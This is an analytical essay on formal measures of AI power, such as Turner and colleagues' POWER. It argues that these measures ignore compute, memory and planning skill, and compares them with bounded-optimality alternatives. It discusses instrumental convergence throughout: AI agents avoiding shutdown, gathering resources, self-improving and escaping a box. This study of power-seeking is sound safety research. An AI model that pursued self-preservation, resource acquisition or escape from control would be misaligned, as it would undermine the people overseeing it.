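# Compute, memory and self-improvement as power: what optimal-policy measures leave out

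## Power measured by what a perfect planner could achieve

In the theory of artificial agents, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with most things they might want, and imprisonment takes power away. Researchers have tried to measure power largely because they worry that advanced AI systems with very different goals might all try to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with nearly any goal. With a numerical measure, researchers can prove which actions bring an agent more power in a given environment and how many goals favour those actions.

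The best-known measures of power assume that the agent finds the best possible plan for whatever goal it has. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but the measures may undervalue faster computers, larger memories and better reasoning methods, which are useful in large part because they help an agent find better plans.

### A robot in four rooms

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a simplified model of an agent that acts in the world step by step. For example, a robot might start in the hall of a four-room building. The hall has two doors. The left door leads to a closet and locks permanently behind the robot. The right door leads to a workshop, which connects to a study. The robot can stay in either the workshop or the study, or walk between them, but it cannot go back to the hall.

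The rooms are the states of the process, and the actions are going through a door and staying put. The floor plan determines the transitions, which are the probabilities of each next state after the robot acts. Every transition here is certain, but in general transitions can be random. The robot's goal comes from a separate reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The robot receives that number for every time step it spends there. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>.

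A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in every situation. The robot has eight of them: two choices in the hall, times two in the workshop, times two in the study. Suppose the reward is 0 in the hall, 0.5 in the closet, 0.2 in the workshop and 0.8 in the study, and γ is 0.9. Going left gives 0.5 at every step after the first, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5. Going right and staying in the study gives 0.2 once and then 0.8 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.18 + 6.48 = 6.66. No policy does better from the hall, so staying in the study is part of an optimal policy, one that achieves as much of the given goal as any policy could. The optimal value of the hall for this reward function is 6.66.

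Finding the best of eight policies takes a minute. But the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so a process with ten actions and a hundred states has 10<sup>100</sup>. Optimal value is defined as the maximum over all of them, however hard the best one is to find.

### The POWER formula

Optimal value measures how well an agent could do at a single goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a measure of power from it by averaging over many goals. They write the measure in capitals, as POWER:

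$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

In the formula, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of state *s* for the reward function *R*. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which describes the goals the agent might have and how likely each one is. The rewards from the next step onwards carry a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). The fraction in front is the inverse of this weight. Multiplying by it turns the sum into an average reward per step and keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

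Suppose each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the closet the robot has one possible future, so after the subtraction and rescaling only the closet's own reward remains, which averages 1/2. In the workshop the robot can settle in either of two rooms, and a perfect planner settles in the better one. The chance that both rewards fall below *x* is *x*², so the larger of the two averages 2/3. The closet therefore has a POWER of 1/2 and the workshop a POWER of 2/3, the figures Turner and colleagues give for states with the same structure.

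Each additional option raises POWER by less. From the hall the robot can end up in any of three rooms, and as γ approaches 1 the POWER of the hall approaches 3/4. POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in the states it reaches. If the robot could step into the study but had to return to the workshop at the next step, it could spend only half its time in a good study, and at γ = 0.9 the POWER of the workshop would fall from 0.67 to about 0.59.

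One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states where the agent has more POWER. For the robot in the hall, going right is more power-seeking than going left, because going right gives it a POWER of 2/3 and going left gives it 1/2. If an action can have several results, the comparison uses the average POWER of the states that may follow.

An action that brings more power is not necessarily the best one for a particular goal. If the closet gives a reward of 1 and every other room gives 0, the robot should go left. The main results of Turner and colleagues account for this by considering every version of a reward function that arises from shuffling the same rewards among the states. The goal above has four versions, one for each room that might hold the 1. Left is best if the 1 is in the closet, and right is best if it is in the workshop or the study. If it is in the hall,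 which the robot is about to leave for good, the choice makes no difference. Right is therefore the better choice in two versions and left in one. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when the futures open after one action contain a copy of the futures open after another, the first action is optimal in at least as many versions as the second, whatever reward function one starts from.

A related theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. In Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. For most ways of shuffling the rewards while keeping the game's rules the same, the best policy avoids dying immediately.

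"Most" therefore means most relabellings of the rewards, and the result fails for many individual goals. The paper acknowledges that designers try to write good reward functions rather than choosing them by shuffling rewards. It also gives an example in which the action that leads to more POWER is usually not the best one. One action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. The theorems concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues caution that real systems rarely learn optimal policies, though an appendix sketches a version of POWER for suboptimal agents.

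Empowerment, an older measure, leaves out rewards and measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, whose definition Turner and colleagues use, define it as the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and its observation *n* steps later. Mutual information here means how much one could learn about the observation from knowing the actions. When every transition is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. The closet scores 0 bits and the workshop 1 bit. The hall scores 1 bit at one step and about 1.6 at two, since the study then comes within reach. Turner and colleagues object to this dependence on an arbitrary horizon, and they give an environment in which the score keeps alternating between odd and even *n*. Like POWER, empowerment takes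 the best case over the agent's behaviour, so a state scores highly if some way of acting would give the agent control, whether or not the agent could work out what that way is.

### What the informal lists contain

The worry behind these measures predates the formulas and is usually called instrumental convergence. An agent wants an instrumental goal for the sake of something else and a final goal for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its goal across many final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Critics including the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad have since questioned the argument that agents will seek power.

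The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument a few years earlier. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists several "drives" of goal-seeking systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The systems' drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves come first, followed by drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

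Omohundro's running example is a robot built to win at chess. Once somebody unplugs it, the robot wins no more games, so almost any plan for winning includes staying plugged in. Resources matter because all computation and physical work use up space, time, matter and energy. Self-improvement matters because a system has to discover and install an improvement only once, but benefits from it for as long as the system lasts. In a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro said that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, "is going to have better performance forever" (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

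Bostrom lists five things that help an agent achieve its goals. Survival lets the agent keep working towards them, and keeping its goals unchanged means it will continue to pursue the present ones. Better technology gets more out of the same inputs, and more resources provide more inputs. Finally, cognitive enhancement improves the agent's rationality and intelligence, which tends to improve its decisions and make it more likely to achieve its goals.

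Bostrom attaches more conditions to the value of cognitive enhancement than Omohundro does, making it depend on an agent's goals, circumstances and existing abilities. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. Knowledge and intelligence also take time, effort and storage, and an agent may do better with less of them. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life and then digests part of its own brain. But he expects an agent with open-ended goals to value cognitive enhancement very highly if it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

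### Compute, memory and skill

Things that help an agent think appear under several headings in these lists. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) places the chess robot's pursuit of more computing power under the drive for resources, its pursuit of a better search algorithm under efficiency, and its pursuit of a complete redesign of itself under self-improvement. Bostrom likewise puts faster algorithms under technology and extra computers under resources. Sorting these goods by what they do for the agent divides them more cleanly. A cognitive resource is something that helps an agent choose better without changing which actions are available.

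Compute is the number of calculation steps the agent can carry out. A chess robot with a faster processor examines more positions before its clock runs out. Memory is what the agent can store and recall, such as a library of openings or the positions it has already analysed. Skill is the quality of the agent's planning procedure, the method it actually uses to turn a goal into a policy. A robot with a better search algorithm finds a stronger move with the same processor and storage. Changes in the robot's compute, memory or skill don't change which moves are legal.

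Memory is the least obvious member of the group, since people also value memories for other reasons. But Omohundro (2007) argued in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that for a rational agent, memory serves only to help it make better future decisions. A record of something that will never matter again is worth nothing to such an agent, while a lesson about tigers that could save its life is worth all the space it needs. Omohundro also described memory and processing as competing for the same hardware, which an agent should divide so that a little more of either would help it equally. The two can also substitute for each other, since a robot that has stored the answer to a position need not work it out again.

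The division matches common intuitions about what would make an AI system formidable. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) responds to the claim that an AI could never take over the world by listing advantages it might have over humans. These include serial reasoning up to a million times faster than the brain's, reliable and easily extended memory, and the ability to read and rewrite its own implementation. They correspond closely to compute, memory and a route to greater skill.

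A physical computer helps its owner think, but the owner can also sell it or use it to run a factory, which makes new actions possible. A measure of power might count those other uses but not the help with thinking.

Informal writing on power counts self-improvement as a gain in power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) holds that an agent plainly gains power when it improves its own thinking, just as it does when it acquires resources or information. The POWER formula handles survival and resources well. It ranks survival above shutdown for the same reason it ranks the workshop above the closet, and it rewards any resource that opens another room. But the workshop's value of 2/3 assumes that the robot always settles in the better of the two rooms. Would the robot's POWER rise at all if it became better at thinking?

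## Testing whether a measure gives weight to thinking

It would not. A simple test shows this, and anyone can run the same test on other measures of power.

The test compares two situations with the same states, actions, transitions, distribution of goals and discount rate, but whose agents differ in one cognitive resource, such as processor speed. If the measure gives them different values, it gives that resource some weight as an aid to thought. Equal values suggest a gap in the measure only if the resource could have helped. A robot in the closet has one possible future, so any sensible measure would score a fast robot and a slow one the same.

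A hall with ten doors is a better test. Each door leads to a room that the robot can never leave, and the rooms have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, as before. The robot stores its goal as a long formula and needs a minute to calculate one room's reward from it. It has two minutes to choose a door, which is enough time to evaluate two rooms. With a processor five times as fast, it could evaluate all ten.

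The largest of *n* such rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1). So if each robot enters the best room it has examined, the slow one averages 2/3 and the fast one 10/11, or about 0.91. But the POWER of the hall is 10/11 for both, because the calculation uses the largest of the ten rewards no matter how many rooms the robot had time to examine.

### Why POWER stays the same

The proof takes a few lines. Write $V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)$ for the value of following policy π from state *s*, and Π for the set of policies. With the maximum inside optimal value written out, the POWER formula becomes:

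$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\big(V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big)\Big]$$

Turner and colleagues define Π as the set of all functions from states to actions, so the states and actions determine it. The value of each policy depends on the transitions, the reward function and γ, and the average depends on $\mathcal{D}$. The two situations in the test share all of these. The maximum value over Π is therefore the same in both for every reward function, and so is the average.

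The argument applies to processors and any other resource that does not change those ingredients, and to any measure that takes the best case over a set of behaviours that the environment alone determines. Empowerment is one such measure, since it depends only on the transitions and the horizon.

Turner and colleagues also show that the POWER of a state can never exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state has this maximum POWER if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. If the robot could also choose to remain in the hall, it would have eleven such states and a POWER of 11/12, the maximum for that environment. The slow robot would have this POWER even with nine of its eleven options unexamined, so better thinking could not increase it.

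### Skill and memory

To test for skill, we can give two robots the same processor but different planning procedures. One works through the rooms in order and runs out of time after two. The other uses algebra to find the formula's highest value directly. POWER is again 10/11 for both, because the formula doesn't include the planning procedure. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the maximum with the policy that a planning procedure, written pol, returns. Ordinary POWER is the special case in which pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, so using it assumes perfect skill.

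Memory needs a slightly different argument, because a diary does give a robot more policies. Its action no longer has to depend only on the room it is in, so it can follow rules such as "spend two steps in the study, then one in the workshop, and repeat". But these extra policies don't raise the highest value the robot can achieve. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent sees the present state in full, so a record of the past doesn't help it predict what will happen next. Turner and colleagues rely on a standard theorem that every reward function has at least one optimal policy that ignores the past.

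Rewards also depend only on the current state. A robot whose goal is to visit each room exactly once needs to know where it has been, so to express that goal, a modeller has to include the list of visited rooms in the state. The robot can then read the list without remembering anything.

### Information without calculation

Real agents rarely see everything, so an obvious fix is to add uncertainty about the world, which gives memory a use. Suppose a lamp at the entrance shows which of two doors leads to the better room, and the robot cannot see the lamp from the doors. A robot that remembers the lamp chooses correctly, while one that forgets has to guess. But the measure reflects this difference only if it restricts the forgetful robot to rules that robot can carry out. If the measure takes the maximum over every rule based on the full history of observations, every robot scores as if it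 had perfect recall.

In an optimal-policy measure, uncertainty gives value to information but not to calculation. A door might have a keypad that accepts one attempt at a four-digit code. In the first version, someone picked the code at random and sealed it in an envelope. The best policy that leaves the envelope shut has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so access to the envelope is worth a great deal. In the second version, a sign says that the code is the four digits of π starting at the trillionth decimal place. A powerful computer would greatly help any real agent, but it adds nothing to the measure, because arithmetic determines the correct entry and the optimal policy types it without having to calculate it.

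Information theory's two classic quantities also give no weight to computation. Shannon information depends on how improbable an outcome is, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains, both assume an observer with unlimited compute, and under both a deterministic calculation cannot meaningfully add information. The paper's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, so by either standard AlphaZero learned next to nothing, even though the resulting models are large and play at a superhuman level.

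Finzi and colleagues also discuss pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret seed into a long string that no practical algorithm can tell from random noise. If the keypad's code changed daily and came from such a generator, a perfect planner with enough old codes could try every seed and predict tomorrow's code. A real agent could study the same codes for years without succeeding, but an optimal-policy measure would treat it as if it knew tomorrow's code. Finzi and colleagues respond by defining a measure of information that depends on the observer's compute, though it applies to data, not power.

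### When a computer does count

The proof requires the two situations to have the same states, actions and transitions. A computer can break this condition in several ways, and it can raise POWER when it does.

If the robot can trade its computer to a shopkeeper for the key to an eleventh room, the POWER of the hall rises from 10/11 to about 11/12 when γ is close to 1. A gold bar that could buy the same key would raise it equally. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the host Daniel Filan asked Turner about someone who invents the computer and sells copies, so that inventor and buyer can both do more. POWER would count the new things they can do, but not whether they get better at choosing among those things.

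In the same interview, Turner described an agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and can spend a step upgrading itself to reach that place too. The upgrade raises the agent's power slightly because it adds a destination. This kind of self-improvement passes the test, but an upgrade that helped the agent decide where to go would fail it.

A computer can also act faster than its owner. Suppose a robot takes one action per second and is trying to balance a pole on its hand in a gusty room. No policy succeeds, because the pole falls between actions. A controller wired to the arm can react a thousand times a second, so the robot can keep the pole upright. The gain comes from reacting faster to gusts that nobody could have predicted. POWER counts this gain, as it would count a longer arm, because the robot can now maintain a state that it couldn't before.

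Finally, the agent may have a rival. A single-agent model treats the rival's behaviour as part of the transitions, so a rival who plans better changes what the agent can achieve. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* defines a player's POWER as the highest reward the player could expect, averaged over possible goals, while the other players keep their current strategies. Suppose a win at chess gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1, with draws counted as wins for Black. Perfect play easily beats a beginner, so when two beginners play each other, both have a POWER close to 1, although only one of them can win.

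Suppose one beginner learns to play perfectly. Because the game has no ties, one side must have a strategy that beats any opponent, and we can assume the improved player has that side. The opponent's POWER drops to −1, but the improved player's POWER stays near 1 because the formula already assumed perfect play. Stavrianos proves a general version of this result for games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same constant. The sum of their POWER is at least that constant, and equals it exactly when every player is responding as well as possible to the others.

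Only the opponent's skill, then, affects this measure. Filan summed up the result on AXRP: "Everyone's really powerful as long as everyone's really bad at stuff." An agent can protect its POWER by denying a rival a computer, but it can't raise its POWER by using that computer to think better.

### Putting the processor into the environment

A modeller could make the processor part of the state, so that buying one is an action with consequences, but the measure would still give no weight to the thinking it does. Suppose a computer in the ten-door hall prints the number of the best room after an hour's work. One policy waits for the printout and follows it. But Π also contains the policy that walks straight to the best room and starts collecting the reward an hour earlier. The formula uses a separate policy for each goal, so the robot never has to find out which room its goal favours. The best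 policy already contains the answer the processor would compute, so spending time or money on the processor can only lower the value.

Adding a processor to the state can still raise POWER for reasons unrelated to computation. The robot that can move between the workshop and the study has a POWER of 2/3. If it also has a computer that it can switch on or off from either room, there are four states, such as "study, computer on". When each state has its own random reward, POWER rises to 4/5 as γ approaches 1. A lamp would have the same effect. The extra POWER comes from goals that favour a lit or unlit screen for its own sake, and it disappears if the goals concern only the rooms. Replacing the computer with a lamp is therefore a useful check on any model that seems to reward compute.

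This fits poorly with one of the examples that motivated the theory. Turner and colleagues begin with a scenario from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, turns the planet into computing hardware. A proof is a finite string of characters, and an optimal policy types it out from the first keystroke without needing the planet. Taking over the planet may still score higher on POWER because it opens up more outcomes, but POWER cannot capture Minsky's reason, which was that the agent needed the hardware to think.

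### Lottery tickets, soldiers and chess

Scoring every agent as a perfect planner leads to some strange results, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with a lottery. Some policy has the buyer pick the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the buyer has the power to win. The problem arises when the winning number is already fixed. If the draw is random and comes after the purchase, no policy beats the odds. A measure that accounts for the buyer's uncertainty also handles the fixed number correctly, because a buyer who can't see the number has to guess.

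Turner gave a more vivid case in a short talk on 28 June 2020, posted under the name TurnTrout. A dozen soldiers are about to shoot a prisoner. By the standard of average optimal value, the prisoner is probably still quite powerful. Human brains are not secure systems, Turner suggested, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate everyone watching. Every optimal policy would begin with those twitches and then pursue its goal. Turner argued that such policies are not "cognitively accessible" to the prisoner, and that a better measure would assess how well this particular person could achieve many goals.

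Readers disagreed about whether the twitches exist. Below the copy that TurnTrout posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied "What?" Another pointed to epilepsy as evidence that seeing something can disable a brain, and a third found the idea plausible but would not call it probable. The measure is hard to apply here because the prisoner's POWER depends on whether a sequence of movements that nobody has ever found is possible. Accounting for the prisoner's uncertainty about the details of these twelve brains would remove some of that POWER, but not the part that comes from what a perfect reasoner could work out from facts already available.

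Chess has no hidden facts, since both players see the whole board and know the rules. If a beginner has a position in which perfect play forces a win after fifty precise moves, the position's optimal value is a win, just as it would be for a grandmaster. But the beginner will probably lose against a strong opponent. Adding uncertainty about the world can't correct the measure here, because the beginner lacks only the ability to calculate the moves.

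### Does a prisoner with a plan already have the power?

After the 2020 talk, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, raised a related puzzle. An agent that escapes its box seems to gain power, because it can do things it couldn't before. But if the agent can think of a good escape plan while still inside, doesn't it have that power already?

Apart from a deduction for delay, an agent that can escape has as much POWER inside as outside, because it can escape first and then reach whatever it could have reached from outside. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one certain step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, walking out through an unlocked door therefore changes POWER by no more than 0.01. Thinking of the plan doesn't change POWER at all, so a prisoner who has never noticed that the door is unlocked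 has the same POWER as one who is about to open it.

Turner called this "the big issue" with understanding power through optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs does not expect its power to grow, because it has already accounted for its likely future. It sees itself gain or lose power when something surprises it. If Turner were in the box and thought escaping was too hard, Turner would feel more powerful only once somebody opened it.

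This answer works well for surprises that come from outside, but it is less clear what it implies when the prisoner works out the plan alone. The prisoner can now get out, even though nothing in the world has changed and the prisoner has observed nothing new. A perfect reasoner never has such moments, because it immediately sees every consequence of what it knows. For a limited agent, they may be the most important gains in power.

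### POWER as an upper bound

There is a good defence of POWER against all these cases, which is to read it as a statement about places. For any single goal, no policy achieves more than the optimal value. Averaging over goals preserves the inequality, so for every planning procedure:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)\ \le\ \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)$$

The left side is the appendix version, which scores what the agent's own procedure achieves. Ordinary POWER is then an upper bound on what any agent, however clever, could achieve from that state. On this reading, the slow and fast robots should get the same score, because 10/11 depends only on the hall.

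Such a bound is useful to someone who doesn't know how capable an agent is. If a cell has low POWER, no amount of intelligence will help the occupant. We can also read the high POWER of Turner's prisoner as a warning that armed guards may not hold a sufficiently clever captive. The guards will probably shoot an ordinary captive, so the bound is much less informative in that case.

The defence weakens when POWER is used to rank actions, as in the definition of power-seeking, because an agent may do better in a place where the upper bound is lower. Suppose one corridor leads to a hall with ten doors, where the robot needs two minutes to work out each room's reward, and another leads to a hall with three doors, where it needs forty seconds per room. The robot has two minutes in either hall. With ten doors it can examine only one room. Its best strategy is to enter that room if the reward is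 above 1/2 and otherwise pick another at random, for an average reward of 5/8. With three doors it can examine every room and averages 3/4. POWER is 10/11 for the first hall and 3/4 for the second, so taking the first corridor counts as power-seeking, even though this robot would get a higher average reward by taking the second.

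## Replacing the perfect planner with a limited one

A measure that ranks the two corridors by how well this robot would do has to include the robot's budget, which is the compute or memory it may use to choose and carry out a policy. There are several ways to build such a measure, and one of the most natural reintroduces the original problem.

### Four measures of power

POWER scores a policy π by the average reward per step that it earns after the current state:

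$$G^{\pi}_R(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\big(V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big)$$

Other measures can use this score with a different planner. Let *M* be a machine with a certain speed and memory, and let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs ℓ that it can run.

$$\begin{aligned}
P_{\text{policy}}(s)&=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}G^{\pi}_R(s)\Big]\\
P_{\text{tailored}}(s,M)&=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_M}G^{\ell}_R(s)\Big]\\
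P_{\text{shared}}(s,M)&=\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_M}\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[G^{\ell(R)}_R(s)\Big]\\
P_{\text{own}}(s,\text{pol})&=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[G^{\text{pol}(R)}_R(s)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The best-policy measure is POWER itself. The tailored-program measure replaces the best policy for each goal with the best program for each goal. The shared-program measure uses the single program that does best on average across all goals, and gives it the goal as input. The own-procedure measure averages the results of the planning procedure that the agent actually uses, without maximizing over anything.

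The tailored and shared formulas differ mainly in the order of the maximum and the average. In the tailored formula, the program is chosen after the goal is known, while in the shared formula it is chosen before.

In the ten-door hall, the robot has time to examine two rooms. Suppose it may enter only a room that it has examined. If its goal favours room seven, one of the programs in $\mathcal{L}_M$ is "examine room seven and go in", which uses half the budget and earns the highest reward in the building. Every goal has a program like this, so the tailored-program measure gives the hall 10/11, the same as the POWER of a perfect planner. The value would still be 10/11 if the robot could examine only one room.

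The shared program cannot hard-code room seven, because the next goal may favour room two, so it has to read each goal and calculate. By symmetry, it doesn't matter which two rooms it examines, so its score is 2/3, the same as the slow robot's. With time to examine five rooms, it would score 5/6. If a robot that examines two rooms may also choose an unexamined one, it should do so whenever both examined rewards are below 1/2, which raises its score from 2/3 to 17/24, or about 0.71. These figures are an illustration, not a published result.

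More generally, the tailored-program measure equals POWER whenever the machine can hold and run some optimal policy for each goal. It falls below POWER only if the optimal policies are too long to store or too slow to carry out. So it counts the hardware needed to follow a plan and leaves out the hardware needed to find one. The four scores always come in the same order, as long as the agent's own procedure is among the programs that *M* can run:

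$$P_{\text{own}}\le P_{\text{shared}}\le P_{\text{tailored}}\le P_{\text{policy}}$$

The same problem arises when comparing the capabilities of computer systems. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) measures the performance a system can reach with a given amount of work, while limiting how much information about the task it may receive. Without that limit, the input "can contain the finished answer", and the system only has to copy it out. In one example, a procedure searches for a hidden string of *n* bits by testing the candidates in order. It may need 2<sup>n</sup> tests, and each bit of help halves that number. A 20-bit string may take about a million tests with no help, 1,024 with ten bits of help and one with all twenty.

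Hints have the same effect in the ten-door hall. With one bit, the robot could learn which pair, rooms one and two or rooms three and four, contains the best of those four rooms. Examining that pair would raise its average from 2/3 to 4/5. Two bits can identify which of four pairs contains the best room, for an average of 8/9, and three bits cover all five pairs and bring the average to 10/11. The tailored-program measure in effect gives the robot as many free hints as it can use.

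Giving the agent its goal as an input does not solve the problem unless the agent also has limited means. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal agent as one policy that receives the goal and maximizes the chance of achieving it, for every goal in a set. Such a policy can list the best action for each goal, so on average it does as well as POWER's perfect planner. The paper also defines a bounded agent, whose failure rate on goals up to a certain complexity stays within a set margin of the optimal agent's. That definition bounds the agent's performance directly, whereas in the shared-program measure, performance follows from limits on the machine.

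### Bounded optimality

The idea of looking for the best program rather than the best action comes from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they wanted a standard of rationality that a real computer could meet, and found three existing standards inadequate.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. Computing that action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. A metalevel-rational agent picks the best combination of thinking and action for each decision. But deciding how to think also takes time, and it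 is often harder than the original problem.

Russell and Subramanian's account of metalevel rationality in chess comes close to describing the flaw in the tailored-program measure. When each move has a time limit, the metalevel-rational player carries out whichever sequence of search steps selects the best move, among all the sequences that finish in time. Russell and Subramanian expect that move to match the perfectly rational player's in most cases, which is unsurprising, since only someone who already knows the best move can tell which search would lead to it. They also note that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide when the designer builds an agent for a single decision in a single situation.

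Bounded optimality starts from an architecture, a fixed interpreter that runs a program one time step at a time. At each step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest observation, and it produces a new internal state and an action. If the program is still thinking, the action may be to do nothing. A program ℓ running on a machine *M* therefore produces a definite history in each environment *E*, and *V*(ℓ, *M*, *E*) is the utility of that history. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest average utility over the environments that the agent might face:

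$$\ell_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_M}\ \sum_{E}p(E)\,V(\ell,M,E)$$

A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those must have the best expected results under tournament conditions. So a bounded-optimal chess program exists for that computer, although Russell and Subramanian, who give this example, do not identify it.

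The utility function in this definition belongs to the designer, and the program need not represent it. We can turn this definition into the shared-program measure by making the goal the program's first observation and including environments with a range of goals. One program must then serve every goal.

The value of a bounded-optimal program, unlike POWER, depends on processor speed. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, three decision procedures take two, five and seven seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline, the best program is the best procedure that finishes in time. It is worth 0.2 with four seconds, and 0.7 with eight seconds or with four seconds on a processor twice as fast.

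Performance also depends on the program a machine runs. In a simulated mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian compared the best single neural network for reading addresses with the best sequence of networks. The sequence starts with quick networks and moves on to slower, more accurate ones until the next letter arrives. At around six letters a minute, it performed about 7% better than the single network on the same hardware. The shared-program measure gives some weight to compute but none to improvements in skill like this one, because it assumes that every machine is already running its best program.

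### Which plans can an agent find?

Measuring what a particular person could achieve requires defining which solutions a human could find. In the discussion after Turner's 2020 talk, Ben Pace pointed out that this definition was missing and had no good sense of how to supply it. The same question arises for each AI system. Turner suggested giving the planning algorithm only a certain amount of past experience, or stopping its search after a certain time, but had no clean answer.

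Under one possible definition, which the shared-program measure provides, a plan is findable if the machine's best program would produce it within the budget. But the best program may be unknown, and a brilliant program may be as hard to find as a brilliant plan.

A more specific problem is that a single program, though it cannot contain the answer for each goal, can contain any fact that is useful for all of them. The keypad whose code is four distant digits of π has the same code whatever the agent wants from the room behind it. The best program therefore has those four digits written into it, and the measure again ignores the work of calculating them. The same applies to Turner's prisoner. If some series of twitches would disable the soldiers, it would do so whatever the prisoner planned to do next, so the best program begins with the twitches and the prisoner still counts as powerful.

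One repair, suggested by Russell and Subramanian's average over environments, is to fix the program first and then draw both the surroundings and the goal at random. Suppose the sign on the keypad could name any position in π up to 10<sup>30</sup>. No machine could store all the codes, so the program would have to calculate the one it needed, and a faster machine would help. Likewise, if the soldiers' brains could differ in many ways, the program would have to work out suitable twitches from what the prisoner could see.

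This repair requires choosing how much the surroundings vary. The program can memorize the answers if they hardly vary, but if they vary too much, the measure treats the agent as ignorant of things it knows, such as the layout of its own building. There may be no neutral setting between the two. Someone interested in one particular agent may find it easier to use the program that agent has than to look for the best one.

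### Using the agent's own planning procedure

The own-procedure measure is the suboptimal version of POWER from Turner and colleagues' appendix. They informally describe the policy that pol returns as the best one the agent knows about.

Their example has five final states. The agent begins at a fork, where it has 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup> actions, a number with ten billion zeros. Half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions in a simulator will soon learn to reach both final states on the left and the fifth state on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to the third and fourth.

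With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and future rewards counting as much as present ones, the scores are as follows.

| Planning procedure | At the fork | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Plans perfectly | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the fork, the agent's power rises as its procedure improves, although the environment stays the same. The random agent averages over whatever it reaches and has power 1/2. The partly informed agent picks the best of three final states and has power 3/4, and the perfect planner picks the best of five and has power 5/6.

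A perfect planner can choose from three final states on the right branch and two on the left, so going right is the power-seeking action. The partly informed agent can reliably reach only one final state on the right, and the options it cannot find there add nothing to its power. Its power is 2/3 if it goes left and 1/2 if it goes right, so for this agent going left is the power-seeking action.

This agent lacks knowledge rather than compute. It doesn't know which actions do what, and a perfect planner with the same uncertainty would also prefer the left. But pol can also represent a lack of time. In the ten-door hall, pol could be a procedure that examines two rooms and enters the better one, or a wasteful one that examines the same room twice to check the arithmetic. On identical hardware, the first scores 2/3 and the second scores 1/2.

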